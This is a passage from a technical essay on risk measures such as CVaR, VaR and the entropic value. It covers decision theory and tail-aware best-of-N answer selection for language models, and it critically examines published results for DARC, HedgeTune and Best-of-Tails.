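Föllmer and Weber find coherence less compelling than convexity because coherence also requires positive homogeneity. Under homogeneity, if a position is acceptable, so is one a million times larger, even though a loss on that scale could bankrupt a bank. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) shows that unless a homogeneous measure is as strict as considering only the worst case, a regulator cannot rule out in advance that investors will find ways to keep raising expected returns without raising measured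 risk.

The entropic value has a further advantage when decisions come in stages, as they do for an AI agent. Suppose half of an agent's runs hit a snag and end with a score of 2. In the other half, the agent can take a sure 6 or a gamble that pays 9 nine times out of ten and 3 otherwise. Under a mean-CVaR mixture with $w = 0.1$ and α = 0.1, planning to gamble has the higher value at the outset (2.32 against 2.20), because the worst tenth of runs all hit the snag under either plan. Once the agent has avoided the snag, the sure 6 has the higher value (6 against 3.54). Moghimi and Ku call this time inconsistency and warn that applying a risk measure afresh at each step can produce poor policies. According to Föllmer and Schied's 2008 survey, the only convex measures that depend only on the distribution and avoid time inconsistency are the entropic value with a constant β and its limits, the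 mean and the worst case.

### Comparisons that need no weights

Sometimes one distribution is better than another under every spectrum. Reward $X$ has *first-order stochastic dominance* over reward $Y$ if $Q_X(q) \ge Q_Y(q)$ at every $q$. Equivalently, $X$ is no more likely than $Y$ to fall at or below any given threshold. Every spectral measure then ranks $X$ at least as high as $Y$, because its weights are never negative. VaR and the entropic value also rank $X$ at least as high. An auditor who finds dominance therefore does not need to choose α to rank the two rewards.

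But dominance often fails to rank two options. A's ratings are higher than B's at every quantile above 0.1 and lower at every quantile below 0.1, so neither dominates.

Chittepu and colleagues use dominance to control spectral measures in training. For a cost spectrum $\psi$, which puts its largest weights on the highest costs, they split the improvement over the reference policy into two parts:

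$$\rho_\psi(C_{\mathrm{ref}})-\rho_\psi(C_{\mathrm{new}}) = \int_0^1 \psi\,(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}-Q_{\mathrm{new}})_+\,dq \;-\; \int_0^1 \psi\,(Q_{\mathrm{new}}-Q_{\mathrm{ref}})_+\,dq.$$

The first integral covers the quantiles where the new policy is better, and the second covers those where it is worse. RAD's constraint sets a minimum for the first integral only. Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee holds when the second integral is zero, and that this integral typically approaches zero by the end of training.

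An example shows why that condition matters. Suppose every answer from the reference policy costs 10, while the new policy's answers cost 0 in 95% of cases and 100 in the other 5%. With CVaR weights at α = 0.1, the first integral is 5 and the second is 45. The new policy satisfies a constraint that requires an improvement of 5, yet it raises CVaR from 10 to 50. Anyone who relies on such a constraint should ask for both integrals.

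### What the axioms mean for a choice of answers

Monotonicity carries over easily to AI outputs. If every rater likes one answer at least as much as another, no sensible rule should rank the other higher. Some popular rules violate this. Zou and colleagues include a variant of DARC that scores an answer by its mean rating minus a multiple of the standard deviation. If one rater of answer B, which has ten 8s, raises their rating to 10, the mean rises to 8.2 but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.6. With a multiple of 1, the answer's score drops from 8 to 7.6, even though no rater likes it less.

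Translation invariance is useful because pairwise comparisons don't determine the overall level of a prompt's scores. If the scores of two answers to the same prompt both rise by five points, the answers keep the same order under VaR, CVaR, any other spectral measure and the entropic value.

Positive homogeneity means something different in choosing AI outputs than it does in finance. For a bank, multiplying by ten means holding ten times as much of an asset, and there are good reasons to think that this is more than ten times as dangerous. For someone choosing an answer, it usually means that the scores are in different units, which shouldn't affect the choice. So the property that critics dislike in finance is attractive here. Zou and colleagues point out that learned rewards are often determined only up to a shift and a change of scale, and they count insensitivity to shifts as a merit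 of the entropic value. But a change of scale still alters choices based on it unless someone adjusts β to match. A Bradley-Terry fit does fix the scale, but a β tuned to that scale has no meaning for a judge that grades out of 100.

For many scores, only the order deserves trust. VaR then has an advantage that none of the four axioms captures. Its choices stay the same under any strictly increasing rescaling, because the quantile of the rescaled scores is the rescaled quantile. CVaR's choices are guaranteed to stay the same only under shifts and positive scaling. At α = 0.2, CVaR ranks B above A by 8 to 5. Replacing each score $r$ by $e^r$ keeps every rating in the same order, but A's CVaR becomes about 4,053 and B's about 2,981, so CVaR now ranks A above B. VaR at α = 0.2 ranks A first both before and after. That consistency is not a point in favour of A, since VaR at this level does not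 reflect the fatal dose under any scale.

Subadditivity is the hardest axiom to carry over from finance. It concerns the sum of two positions held at once, but a user who receives answer A does not also receive answer B. Choosing at random between answers doesn't create a portfolio either. If one answer always scores 9 and another always scores 3, a coin flip between them gives 9 or 3, while a portfolio split equally between them would always give 6. The coin flip's CVaR at α = 0.5 is 3, which is below the average of the two answers' separate CVaRs. For picking a single answer, the reason to reject VaR is therefore that it ignores how low scores fall beyond the threshold, not its best-known defect, that it can violate subadditivity.

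Losses do need to be summed when harm accumulates. Suppose a company runs two products, each with a 4% chance per year of causing a disaster that costs 100. As in the two-loan example, each product team would report a VaR of zero at α = 0.05, but the company would have a 7.8% chance of at least one disaster. If each team had a CVaR limit instead, the company's CVaR could not exceed the sum of those limits, provided that both teams measure harm in the same units.

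Even in finance, some researchers question whether risk should always fall when firms combine. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* demonstrates that a subadditive capital rule can let a merged company hold so little capital that its risk of a shortfall rises. Föllmer and Weber describe another trade-off. VaR hardly changes when a few extreme outcomes change, so a rater's wrong click has little effect on it, whereas CVaR does respond because it is meant to register extremes. No measure based on the distribution has every desirable property, one of which is elicitability, a technical property that bears on backtesting.

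The table compares the measures as tools for choosing or auditing outputs.

| Measure | What moves it | What it leaves out | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Every outcome, equally | Whether harm is spread out or concentrated | Scores with meaningful distances |
| VaR | One quantile | How bad the outcomes beyond it are | α; the order of the scores is enough |
| CVaR | The average of the worst α | Everything better than the tail, and the spread within it | α; meaningful distances in the tail |
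| Mean-CVaR mixture | Every outcome, with extra weight on the worst α | The spread within the tail | α, $w$ and meaningful distances |
| Exponential spectrum | Every outcome, with weights set by rank | No outcome entirely | $k$ and meaningful distances |
| Entropic value | Every outcome, with weights set by severity | No outcome entirely | β, meaningful distances and a fixed unit |
| First-order dominance | Every quantile | The size of the differences | The order of the scores; there may be no winner |

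## When weighting bad outcomes more heavily is justified

A measure can satisfy every coherence axiom and still be a poor basis for a decision. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the best option is the one with the highest average score, provided the scores measure how much each outcome matters. Someone who selects answers by CVaR must therefore either reject that theory or explain why the average score is not the right one to maximize.

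### The case for the mean

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule in 1944 from preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The entry on rival theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists their axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
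- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: someone who prefers X to Y also prefers "X with probability $p$, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability $p$, otherwise Z", for any Z and any $p$ above zero.

A person who satisfies all four behaves as if maximising the average of a utility function. The person's preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit.

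The utility function should account for the severity of harm. Suppose a hospital is indifferent between two assistants. The first always gives answers with a utility of 8, and the second gives answers with a utility of 9, except for a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error. Their average utilities are equal only if the fatal error has a utility of −999,991. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 8 for the first assistant and −1 for the second. This contradicts the indifference used to set the utility of the fatal error, because CVaR counts the severity of the death a second time.

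The argument holds only if the scores are real utilities; ranking the outcomes correctly isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates this with a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying an umbrella 5 and walking dry without one 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

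Another argument for the mean is that if someone takes the same gamble many times, and the results are independent, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. The same entry includes two objections, that people choose a career only a few times and that trials are often dependent. If one course of antibiotics fails, for example, the next is more likely to fail too. A language model that answers a million questions repeats the gamble often enough, but its results may not be independent.

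### Theories that permit quantile weights

Many people's choices violate the independence axiom, under which an outcome that two options share with equal probability can't change the preference between them. Offered a 10% chance of $5 million or an 11% chance of $1 million, most people choose the 10% chance. Offered $1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most choose the certain million. The two problems differ only in an 89% chance, common to both options, that pays nothing in the first problem and $1 million in the second. This pattern is called the Allais paradox, and no assignment of utilities to the three outcomes reproduces both choices.

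Defenders of expected utility reply that getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than merely getting nothing, because it includes regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if any difference in circumstances can create a new outcome, the axioms may not rule out any preferences.

Other theorists weaken the independence axiom. John Quiggin proposed in 1982 that an outcome's weight should depend on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability. In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987), Yaari replaced independence for mixtures of probabilities with independence for mixtures of payments. Galichon and Henry explain in *Dual Theory of Choice with Multivariate Risks* (2021) that someone who respects first-order dominance and requires independence only among prospects that rise and fall together acts as if using a weighted sum of quantiles.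 With risk-averse weights, that sum is a spectral risk measure.

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps utilities and adds a separate attitude to risk. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, orders the outcomes from worst to best and treats each step up as a benefit that arrives with some probability. With $u_0 = 0$, the value of an option is

$$\mathrm{REU} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r\big(P(\text{utility at least } u_i)\big)\,(u_i-u_{i-1}).$$

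The *risk function* $r$ rises from $r(0)=0$ to $r(1)=1$. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. In Buchak's example, a start-up job has a utility of 1, 4, 6 or 7 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01, and a dull but stable job has a utility of 4. The start-up has a higher expected utility, 4.01 compared with 4. For a cautious person with $r(p)=p^2$, the start-up's value falls to 3.10, so they prefer the stable job. The same function reproduces both popular choices in the Allais paradox if the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

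CVaR is the special case in which $r$ stays at zero until $p$ reaches $1-\alpha$ and then rises linearly to one. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a benefit that occurs in 90% of cases or fewer adds nothing to the score. The function $r(p)=p^2$ is much milder, but answer B still scores higher under it in the ten-rater example, by 8 to 7.48.

These theories give a developer only limited support. Buchak argues that rationality permits this kind of caution but does not require it, and that maximizing ordinary expected utility is also permitted. A person choosing a job can apply their own risk function, but a developer who sets α for millions of users still has to explain why that attitude to risk should apply to them.

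Maximising the entropic value is consistent with independence because, as Zou and colleagues point out, it is equivalent to maximising the average of $-e^{-\beta R}$, which is expected utility with a curved utility function. Using it amounts to claiming that low scores understate how bad the outcomes are. If the scores are already utilities, this too counts severity twice.

### A plan chosen by CVaR and later abandoned

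Giving up independence can also lead to time inconsistency, as it did for the agent that planned a gamble and then preferred a sure score. Plain CVaR has the same effect. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task, for a score of 2, and a 10% chance of hitting an error. After an error, it can either stop and score 0 or attempt a repair that scores 1 with 90% probability and −2 with 10%. The numbers come from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), a study of human planning.

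At the start, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of exactly the runs that hit the error. CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore the average result after an error, which is 0.7 with the repair and 0 without it, so the agent plans to attempt the repair. Once the error has occurred, CVaR covers only the worst tenth of the outcomes that are still possible. The repair now has a CVaR of −2 and stopping has a CVaR of 0, so the agent stops. Measured from the start, stopping gives a CVaR of 0, while the repair would have given 0.7. The agent would accept a slightly lower result to have the decision locked in before it finds out whether the error has occurred.

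Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, found the same problem in an investor who gives equal weight to the mean and to CVaR at α = 0.05. In each of two periods, a risky asset doubles or halves with equal chance, while a safe asset keeps its value. The best initial plan is to split the money evenly between the two assets, then move everything into the risky asset if the first period is good and into the safe one if it is bad. But after a good first period, the investor solves the problem again and moves everything into the safe asset. With a starting wealth of 1, the plan is worth 1.03 by the investor's criterion, but the decisions the investor makes are worth only 0.94, less than the 1 from holding the safe asset throughout.

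One remedy is to commit to the original plan, which means adjusting α after every step. The investor's or agent's later choices then depend on events that can no longer happen. *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming* (Shapiro, 2008) argues that an optimal policy should avoid this. Another remedy is nested CVaR, which works back from the last step to the first, taking the CVaR of the next step's CVaRs. It is consistent but can be extremely cautious. In a longer version of Gagne and Dayan's example, an agent that uses it at α = 0.1 accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 5 with a probability of about one in 10,000, because it averages the worst tenth of outcomes four times in a row.

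The entropic value needs neither remedy. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that, under mild conditions, two periods are enough to rule out almost every other measure that depends only on the distribution of final outcomes. They also show that nested measures become available if the assessment may also depend on when uncertainty resolves.

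These problems matter for agents and long conversations, but they don't count against using CVaR to choose a single answer when no later decision depends on it. A developer who reports a CVaR for an agent or a long conversation should say whether it describes the plan or the choices the agent makes after reassessing its risk at each step.

### Reasons that do not depend on an attitude to risk

A developer who is not averse to risk might still distrust the mean score because reward-model scores are not utilities. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of an improvement from how often people choose it, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that this frequency can badly misrepresent how important the improvement is. If 88% of raters prefer a polite answer to a curt one, and 88% prefer a correct dose to a fatal one, the score gap is about two points in both cases. In that paper's experiments,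 Bradley-Terry scores also poorly predicted the sizes of improvement that raters reported directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and its effects in use, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute utility.

But CVaR averages the same faulty scores. Suppose one of an option's 1,000 answers contains a fatal dose, with a utility of −10,000 but a score of 1, and the other 999 are correctly scored 9. The option's true average is about −1, far worse than an alternative whose answers all have a utility and score of 8. Yet its CVaR at α = 0.1, calculated from the scores, is 8.92, so selecting by CVaR still picks the dangerous option. Only an α below 0.008 would reverse the choice, and choosing it requires knowing how bad the error is and how often it occurs. Someone who knows both can correct the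 scores and use the mean.

Errors at the extremes give a better reason for caution, since best-of-N selection favours answers that the reward model overrates. Marking down answers with uncertain scores can offset some of this. One rule that Zou and colleagues analyse subtracts from an answer's average rating a penalty proportional to

$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its ratings, $K$ the number of candidate answers, $n$ the number of ratings for each and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 ratings instead of 10, the penalty is a tenth as large. An aversion to bad tails would not fade as the data grew, so this is caution about an estimate of the mean, and Zou and colleagues say explicitly that it is not equivalent to CVaR. CVaR over a model's outputs may even aggravate the problem, because it relies entirely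 on the lowest scores, which may be among the least accurate. Neither rule helps if every rater or reward model makes the same mistake.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines whether preference training achieves high average utility when users want different things. It defines *distortion* as the best possible policy's average utility divided by the trained policy's, so a distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had. High distortion is a reason to collect better information about the average. When raters disagree, giving extra weight to the least satisfied is a judgement about fairness, and it requires comparing scores between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if utilities only represent each person's own preferences, there is no clear way to equate one person's 10 with another's.

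CVaR over raters also protects minorities only weakly. A model that disappoints a different tenth of its users on each question has the same per-prompt CVaR as one that disappoints the same tenth every time. For concerns about a particular group, that group's average rating is a better measure. No weighting of opinions can settle a factual question, such as whether a pharmacist is right about a fatal dose.

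Another possible reason to weight bad outcomes more heavily is that some harms cannot be undone. Later good answers cannot compensate a patient who has died. An expected utility theorist will reply that permanence is part of the outcome and belongs in its utility. CVaR ignores permanence, so it gives an embarrassing answer and a lethal one the same weight if they have the same score. The theorist's reply fails for someone who would refuse even the smallest chance of a particular harm in return for better wording. That preference violates continuity, and no finite utility can represent it. CVaR can't represent it either, because it multiplies the weight of a rare outcome by at most $1/\alpha$. An outright prohibition would fit that preference better.

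### One answer and a million answers

Caution about each answer can make a whole deployment worse. Suppose the scores in the ten-rater example are true utilities, and a million users independently ask the question. Nine in ten would get a 9 from answer A and the rest a 1, while everyone would get an 8 from answer B. Selecting by CVaR at α = 0.1 gives B every time, for a total of 8 million. Always selecting A gives an expected total of 8.2 million, with a standard deviation of 2,400. Even in the worst 1% of cases, A's total averages about 8.19 million. A developer who cares only about the tail of the total should therefore choose each answer by its mean.

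This result depends on the users' outcomes being independent. In the earlier case, each of a million answers had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing harm. A single common cause could have the same chance of occurring but make all million answers harmful if it did. A faulty update could be such a cause, since every conversation may run on the same model.

| Measure | Independent failures | One common cause |
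|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in each conversation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| CVaR of harm per conversation, α = 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected total harms | 10 | 10 |
| VaR of the total, α = 0.01 | 18 | 0 |
| CVaR of the total, α = 0.01 | about 19 | 1,000 |
| CVaR of the total, α = 0.00001 | about 27 | 1,000,000 |

No per-conversation measure distinguishes the two cases, and VaR of the total even makes the common cause look safer. CVaR of the total distinguishes them, but at α = 0.01 it would also be 1,000 for the earlier flaw that caused 1,000 harmful answers in one month out of 100. CVaR shows the full size of a shared failure only if the tail level is no larger than the probability of that failure.

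Expected utility theory can justify concern about the common cause without a rank-dependent theory. If harms add up, it treats independent failures and the common cause as equally bad. But a million simultaneous injuries would overwhelm hospitals that could have treated the same number over many years, so the total harm may grow faster than the number of injuries. If it grows with the square of that number, the expected harm is about 110 for independent failures and 10 million for the common cause. A developer comparing mean harm would then strongly prefer independent failures, provided that they measure harm across the whole deployment and have evidence about which failures share a cause.

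## Selecting one answer from several candidates

A developer who has reason to be cautious can select answers more cautiously without retraining the model. Ordinary best-of-N selection relies on one score per candidate. Cautious alternatives collect several scores per candidate, or limit how much the highest scores can influence the choice.

### Why larger pools favour overrated answers

A reward-model score is an answer's quality plus some error, so the highest-scoring answer in a pool tends to be high on both. Suppose quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring of 16 answers then scores 2.5 points above the mean, and half of that lead is error. With 1,000 answers, the lead is 4.6 points, and half is still error. The larger pool yields a better answer on average, but the answer's score overstates its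 quality by more.

Quality can also fall as the pool grows. Suppose one answer in 200 contains an invented citation, which the reward model scores as good scholarship. It ranks these flawed answers above all others and orders the rest correctly. If the flawed answers are the worst, the reward model still orders 99% of random pairs correctly, which would be an excellent benchmark result. But best-of-N returns a flawed answer whenever the pool contains one. The chance of that is 0.5% for a single answer, 8% at N = 16, 39% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 1,000.

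Sriraman and Block use the general result that best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, which limits this effect. A small N therefore offers some protection, but also makes a rare excellent answer harder to find.

### Scoring each candidate several times

Tail-aware selection gathers more evidence about each candidate before choosing. It has four steps:

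1. Draw a pool of candidate answers to the prompt.
2. Obtain several scores for each candidate, from different raters, from different reward models, or from one reward model applied to rewordings of the answer.
3. Reduce each candidate's scores to one number, using a criterion such as the mean, CVaR or the entropic value.
4. Return the candidate with the highest number.

Suppose three candidates, D, E and F, each have eight scores on a scale from 0 to 10. The confidence bound in the table is the mean minus the penalty from the previous section, $\hat\sigma\sqrt{\log(K/\delta)/n}$, with $K=3$ candidates, $n=8$ scores and $\delta=0.05$.

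| Candidate | Scores | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Confidence bound | Entropic value, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 2 | **8.13** | 2 | 6.35 | 4.07 |
| E | 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 6 | 8.00 | 6 | **7.34** | **7.50** |
| F | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.00 | **7** | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The mean selects D, CVaR selects F, and the other two criteria select E. CVaR ranks F above E even though seven of E's eight scores are higher than any of F's. The worst tenth of eight scores is eight tenths of one score, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is the minimum, and the other seven scores have no effect. The estimator that Zou and colleagues use in DARC averages the lowest $\lceil \alpha n\rceil$ scores, which at this α also gives the minimum for any $n$ up to 10.

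The lowest of eight scores is a poor estimate of a tail. If one user in ten would hate an answer, eight randomly chosen raters will include no such user 43% of the time. The lowest score also tends to fall as more scores are collected, which puts a candidate with 20 scores at a disadvantage against an equally good one with eight. A developer needs 100 scores per candidate, or 1,600 for a pool of 16, to have even ten scores in each candidate's worst tenth.

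The confidence bound selects E only because eight scores are too few to estimate D's mean precisely. With 800 scores per candidate in the same proportions, the bound would select D, while the selections under CVaR and the entropic value would stay the same.

"Confidence bound" also promises more than the rule delivers with so few scores. The full bound subtracts a second term, which is the same for every candidate and so does not affect the choice. In the inequality from which Zou and colleagues derive their bound, that term is

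$$\frac{7(b-a)\log(2K/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $b-a$ is the width of the rating scale. For the three candidates above it is about 16 points on a 10-point scale, so the guaranteed lower limit on every mean is below zero. It takes 113 scores per candidate to bring the term under one point. With eight scores, the rule can rank candidates but guarantees nothing about them.

### How DARC selects an answer

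DARC selects the candidate with the highest entropic value. Zou and colleagues also test two variants. DARC-τ first discards candidates whose mean score exceeds their entropic value by more than a set limit. DARC-ε returns the candidate whose scores vary least among those with an entropic value within 0.25 of the best.

In the automated tests, a language model wrote 16 candidates per prompt. A second step reworded each candidate while keeping its facts, numbers and approximate length, and a reward model scored about eight versions of each.

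For the human evaluation, five people rated each answer from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had selected it. The prompts came from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. The paper's design keeps the raters who inform a selection separate from those who evaluate it. However, the headline human results also appear, with identical figures, in an appendix table for DARC-ε run on reward-model scores of rewordings, so the human ratings appear to have been used only to evaluate the selected answers.

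Zou and colleagues compared DARC with ordinary selection and five other methods:

- HedgeTune considers a random subset of the candidates and picks the highest-scoring one. The size of the subset follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean the developer tunes on separate data.
- Caution subtracts a penalty for answers that look unusual.
- MC-Dropout runs the reward model several times with parts of it randomly switched off, and penalises answers whose scores vary.
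- RBoN adds a bonus for answers that the reference policy finds likely.
- DeAL uses the reward model to choose each next word while the answer is being written.

The last column of the table shows the average human rating over the worst 10% of prompts.

| Method | Mean human rating | Average spread between raters | CVaR over prompts, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best-of-N | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
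| HedgeTune | 7.79 | 0.63 | 7.12 |
| Caution | 7.82 | 0.61 | 7.15 |
| DeAL | 7.83 | 0.72 | 7.08 |
| MC-Dropout | 7.73 | 0.64 | 7.19 |
| RBoN | 7.71 | 0.62 | 7.26 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

### Caution or better scoring?

DARC-ε raised the worst-prompt average by 0.89 points and the overall mean by 0.52, although risk aversion should lower the mean. If the selection scores had accurately reflected raters' average opinion, no rule could have achieved a higher mean rating than ordinary selection, which maximises that average. The higher mean therefore suggests that DARC-ε corrected errors in the reward model's scores more than it traded average quality for safety.

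HedgeTune's result supports the same conclusion. HedgeTune ignores some candidates at random, without measuring disagreement. At its default setting, it keeps the top-scoring of 16 candidates about 73% of the time. Yet it achieved 44% of DARC-ε's gain, both in the mean and on the worst prompts. Discarding the top-scoring answer at random helps only if that answer is often overrated.

The paper's example answers also fit this explanation. One prompt asks for the transpose of a product of two matrices. Ordinary selection returned a correct but rambling answer, which raters scored 3, 8, 6, 7 and 6. DARC-ε returned a short answer, which they scored 7, 7, 8, 8 and 7. The short answer has the higher mean, so anyone who had those ratings would have chosen it even without risk aversion.

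DARC-ε gained the most on prompts where raters disagreed most about the ordinary answer. In the least disputed fifth of the 500 prompts, it gained 0.13 points and tied with ordinary selection on 80 of the 100 prompts. In the most disputed fifth, it gained 1.04 points, winning on 51 prompts and losing on 4.

Another table in the appendix also compares absolute human ratings over 500 prompts, but it puts the gain of the ε variant at 0.13 points instead of 0.52, and the paper does not explain the difference. The results also provide little evidence about severe harm, since even ordinary selection averaged 6.73 out of 10 on its worst prompts.

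In automated tests with two language models and two sets of prompts, DARC-ε's average reward was, as expected, lower than ordinary selection's in all four combinations, by 0.07 to 0.14 points. The spread of scores across rewordings fell by 16% to 25%.

Zou and colleagues also report a "tradeoff" score, the mean minus about twice the spread. In the automated tests, this score overlaps with the selection rule, because it rewards a small spread and DARC-ε picks the candidate with the smallest spread from those with nearly the best entropic value. Zou and colleagues therefore treat the score as supporting evidence and rely mainly on the human ratings. The score is also worth recomputing in an audit, because for the most disputed fifth of prompts, the printed values for DARC and DARC-ε are both about 0.3 higher than the printed means and spreads imply. With the recomputed values, DARC-ε still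 leads the other selection rules, but by a smaller margin.

### Whether rewordings can stand in for raters

DARC's automated version uses the spread of scores across rewordings as a stand-in for disagreement between people. The rank correlation between the two is 0.65, but it falls to 0.41 after controlling for average reward and answer length. The automated measure identified 64 of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, compared with 20 expected by chance. That is good enough for deciding which prompts people should check, and Zou and colleagues recommend it for screening, but it is weak evidence of how many users an answer will upset.

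Rewordings also can't reveal a reward model's error if they all keep the feature that causes it. For example, if the model overrates flattery and every rewording keeps the flattery, all the scores will be too high, and none of the criteria in the first table will detect the error. Zou and colleagues therefore tried replacing half of the rewordings with versions that removed flattery, padding and heavy formatting. On prompts chosen to provoke such errors, the average rating over the worst 10% rose from 6.87 to 7.35, compared with 5.83 for ordinary selection. Over all prompts, the mean fell from 8.08 to 7.96.

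DARC can also combine three reward models with a soft minimum, which gives most weight to the least favourable score. DARC-ε's picks then beat the ordinary picks far more often than they lost under each of the three models, but DARC-ε had used the same models to select them.

Rewordings also take longer than reported. Zou and colleagues measured a 2% increase in running time, or about 0.2 seconds, for eight rewordings per candidate. That can cover the extra scoring, but hardly the time a language model needs to write more than 100 rewordings for a pool of 16 candidates.

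### How selection by CVaR performed

DARC's appendix contains the most direct test of CVaR as a selection rule. It uses a larger language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a collection of everyday instructions. A reward model, rather than human raters, scored all the answers.

| Selection rule | Mean reward | Average spread | CVaR over prompts, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
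| Mean | 6.31 | 3.14 | 5.11 |
| CVaR | 5.73 | 3.01 | 5.16 |
| Confidence bound | 5.81 | 2.83 | 5.23 |
| DARC | 5.92 | 2.73 | 5.38 |
| DARC-ε | 6.18 | 2.53 | 5.51 |

Selection by CVaR lowered mean reward by 0.58 points and raised the worst-prompt average by only 0.05, while DARC-ε lowered mean reward by 0.13 points and raised the worst-prompt average by 0.40. The pattern was similar but milder on the prompts with the most variable scores, where CVaR lost 0.26 points of mean reward and gained 0.14 in the tail, while DARC-ε lost 0.18 and gained 0.34.

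One likely reason is that CVaR here is the minimum score, so a single odd rewording can determine it. Another is that the rule uses the worst score for one answer, while the metric covers the worst prompts. The experiment is therefore evidence against selecting by the lowest of a handful of automated scores. It provides little evidence about CVaR with 100 human ratings per candidate, which the comparison did not include.

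### Adjusting caution to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the pattern of scores across the pool to decide how cautious to be on each prompt. Each candidate needs only one score $r$ between 0 and 1. The method gives each candidate a weight and then draws one at random in proportion to the weights:

$$w(r)=\Big(1+\frac{t\,r}{\tau}\Big)^{1/t},\qquad 0<t\le 1.$$

As $t$ approaches 0, the weight becomes $e^{r/\tau}$, an exponential weighting that Hsu and colleagues call optimistic. When $\tau$ is very small, this weighting is almost the same as best-of-N. At $t=1$, the weight is $1+r/\tau$, a linear weighting that they call pessimistic. If $\tau = 0.1$, a candidate that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5 under exponential weighting, but only 1.7 times as likely under linear weighting.

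To set $t$, the method estimates how the highest scores are distributed. If $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score and $k$ is about $\sqrt N$, it computes

$$\hat\kappa=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{1-r_{(k+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}},\qquad t=\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}.$$

This is the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails, applied to the distance between each score and the maximum of 1. Under its model, 63% of answers score within 0.1 of the maximum when $\kappa$ is 5, and 1% do when $\kappa$ is 0.5. Hsu and colleagues call the first pattern heavy-tailed and the second light-tailed. Both terms refer to high reward scores, so a heavy tail here does not mean frequent or severe harm.

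The argument for adapting the weighting compares upper bounds on the loss of true reward. When many answers score near the maximum, aggressive weighting gains little and makes the choice more vulnerable to scoring errors. At $\tau=0.1$, the coefficient on the scoring-error term of the bound is 121 times as large for exponential weighting as for linear weighting. When high scores are rare, exponential weighting gains more because it can separate the few high scorers from the rest. Comparing upper bounds does not prove that one method's actual loss is smaller, but it gives a reason to test adaptive weighting.

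Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on grade-school maths, competition maths and multiple-choice questions, with three language models, four reward models and pools of up to 1,024 answers. An answer key supplied the true reward. As in the earlier GSM8K experiment, accuracy under best-of-N and exponential weighting typically rose and then fell as the pool grew. Linear weighting avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided the decline and reached higher accuracy than linear weighting. A test on open-ended instructions gave a similar result, although there the "true" reward came from another reward model.

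The Hill estimate is noisy for pools of fewer than 50 answers, so it would be unreliable for pools of 16 like DARC's. In most of the experiments, $\kappa_0$ was the median estimate across prompts, so half of the prompts fall on the pessimistic side of $t=0.5$ regardless of how accurate the reward model is.

### Is best-of-N already good enough?

The linear rule comes from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), a theoretical critique of best-of-N. The paper analyses how close a selection method can come to the best achievable expected reward when the reward model is imperfect. This depends on *coverage*, the probability the reference policy already gives to good answers. If coverage is very good, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal. Under more realistic coverage, it lacks tight guarantees, and a large N leads to reward hacking. The paper proposes InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises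 high-scoring answers whose scores are uncertain, and proves that this method is optimal and does not get worse as N grows.

Adam Block, a co-author of that paper, and Ved Sriraman reached a more favourable view of best-of-N in work published at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. They measured success by win rate instead of expected reward. The win rate is the probability that a selected answer beats a random answer from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. They argue that this measure fits reward models better because developers train those models on comparisons.

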